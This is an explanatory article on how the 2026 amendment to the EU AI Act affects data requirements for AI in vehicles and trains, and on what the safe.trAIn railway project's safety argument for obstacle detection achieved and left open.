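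Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This requirement does not directly cover a car's pedestrian detector or a train's track model.

The reason is Article 2(2), which the EU revised in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The revised text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in products under Section B of Annex I. Section B includes the EU laws on approving motor vehicles and on railway interoperability. The list contains Article 6(1) (high-risk classification), Article 60a (real-world testing) and Articles 102 to 112, but not Article 10.

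The data duties can still reach vehicles and trains indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Article 107*, the Commission must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 10, when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under the approval regulation for motor vehicles. The European Commission's *Article 109* sets the same requirement for the regulation on vehicle safety, and the law firm Hannes Snellman lists a corresponding amendment to the railway directive under Article 106. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026.

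The obligation is therefore on the Commission, which can take the requirements "into account" without copying them word for word. A manufacturer has to meet such data requirements only if vehicle or railway law contains them.

Under Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act, the main change for vehicle safety components on 2 August 2028 is that the rule classifying them as high-risk starts to apply, while the data duties in Article 10 still do not. Some summaries are misleading on this point. For example, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the transport partnership ERTICO, gives that date as when high-risk obligations take effect for these components.

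The 2026 amendment adds Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in these products under a plan that the developer agrees with the responsible authority. The stated purpose is to check whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15. A railway company could therefore run a trial to check its data against Article 10, even though that article does not directly bind the company.

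### What safe.trAIn produced and left open

No railway standard covered learned models, so safe.trAIn had to develop its own safety argument. According to Thomas and Conrad, its strategy had five parts: processes adapted to perception, unconventional backups in the system's design, an understanding of what causes the model's behaviour, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation.

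To organise the evidence, the project used a catalogue of AI safety concerns, which are problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. Examples are inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and data drift, a gradual change in what the cameras record. For each concern, the team works through four steps:

1. Decide whether the concern is relevant to the train.
2. Break it into specific goals.
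3. Write a requirement for each goal that an assessor can answer with yes or no.
4. Apply a metric or a remedy, and repeat until the answer is yes.

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the steps on the track model. To limit inaccurate labels, annotators need a precise definition of the track, since one might mark only the rails and another the whole track bed. People must check a set share of the labels, and software must look for suspicious ones. The team also trains one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones, then compares their scores on the same accurately labelled test set. If the difference is small, moderate labelling errors probably do little harm.

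For synthetic images, the requirement is that the model's mIoU on real and synthetic data should differ by no more than a chosen amount. An average can hide a problem here as well. Suppose a model scores 60% on real clear images and 40% on real fog, but 50% on both kinds of synthetic image. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 50%, although the synthetic test overestimates performance in fog by 10 points. Schnitzer and colleagues add a second check that compares the network's activations on real and synthetic data. The first check would be more useful if it compared scores separately for each condition.

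Of the 22 concerns in the catalogue for the train, Zeller and Schnitzer identify ways to address 17, including label errors, unrepresentative data, lack of robustness and an inadequate ODD. The evidence comes from measurements, reviews and documents. They consider one concern irrelevant, that the meaning of "obstacle" could change over time, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is true of people, but new kinds of vehicle may well appear at level crossings.

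Four concerns remained open:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| The gap between synthetic and real data | A convincing demonstration that the gap is small enough |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to identify the corner cases, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations in operation |
| Uncertainty | Any work on the topic within the project, including a reliable runtime monitor |
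| Data drift | A trial of existing monitoring methods on this train |

These gaps affect much of the strategy. Three of the four concerns require a runtime monitor, so the plan to monitor the train in operation depended on a component the project had not shown to be reliable.

The gap between synthetic and real data also weakens the evidence on robustness, a concern that Zeller and Schnitzer say existing methods can address. Schnitzer and colleagues propose testing robustness mainly on altered images, because real images of many conditions are scarce. A model that scores well in artificial fog may perform worse on a line in real fog.

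safe.trAIn did create an example safety case and have it assessed, but the case covered only certain functions and certain aspects of AI. Neither paper reports the thresholds or test results that an approval would need. Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that dealing with every concern in the catalogue would not provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. A team could complete the whole catalogue and still have to show separately that obstacle detection meets the 1% target.
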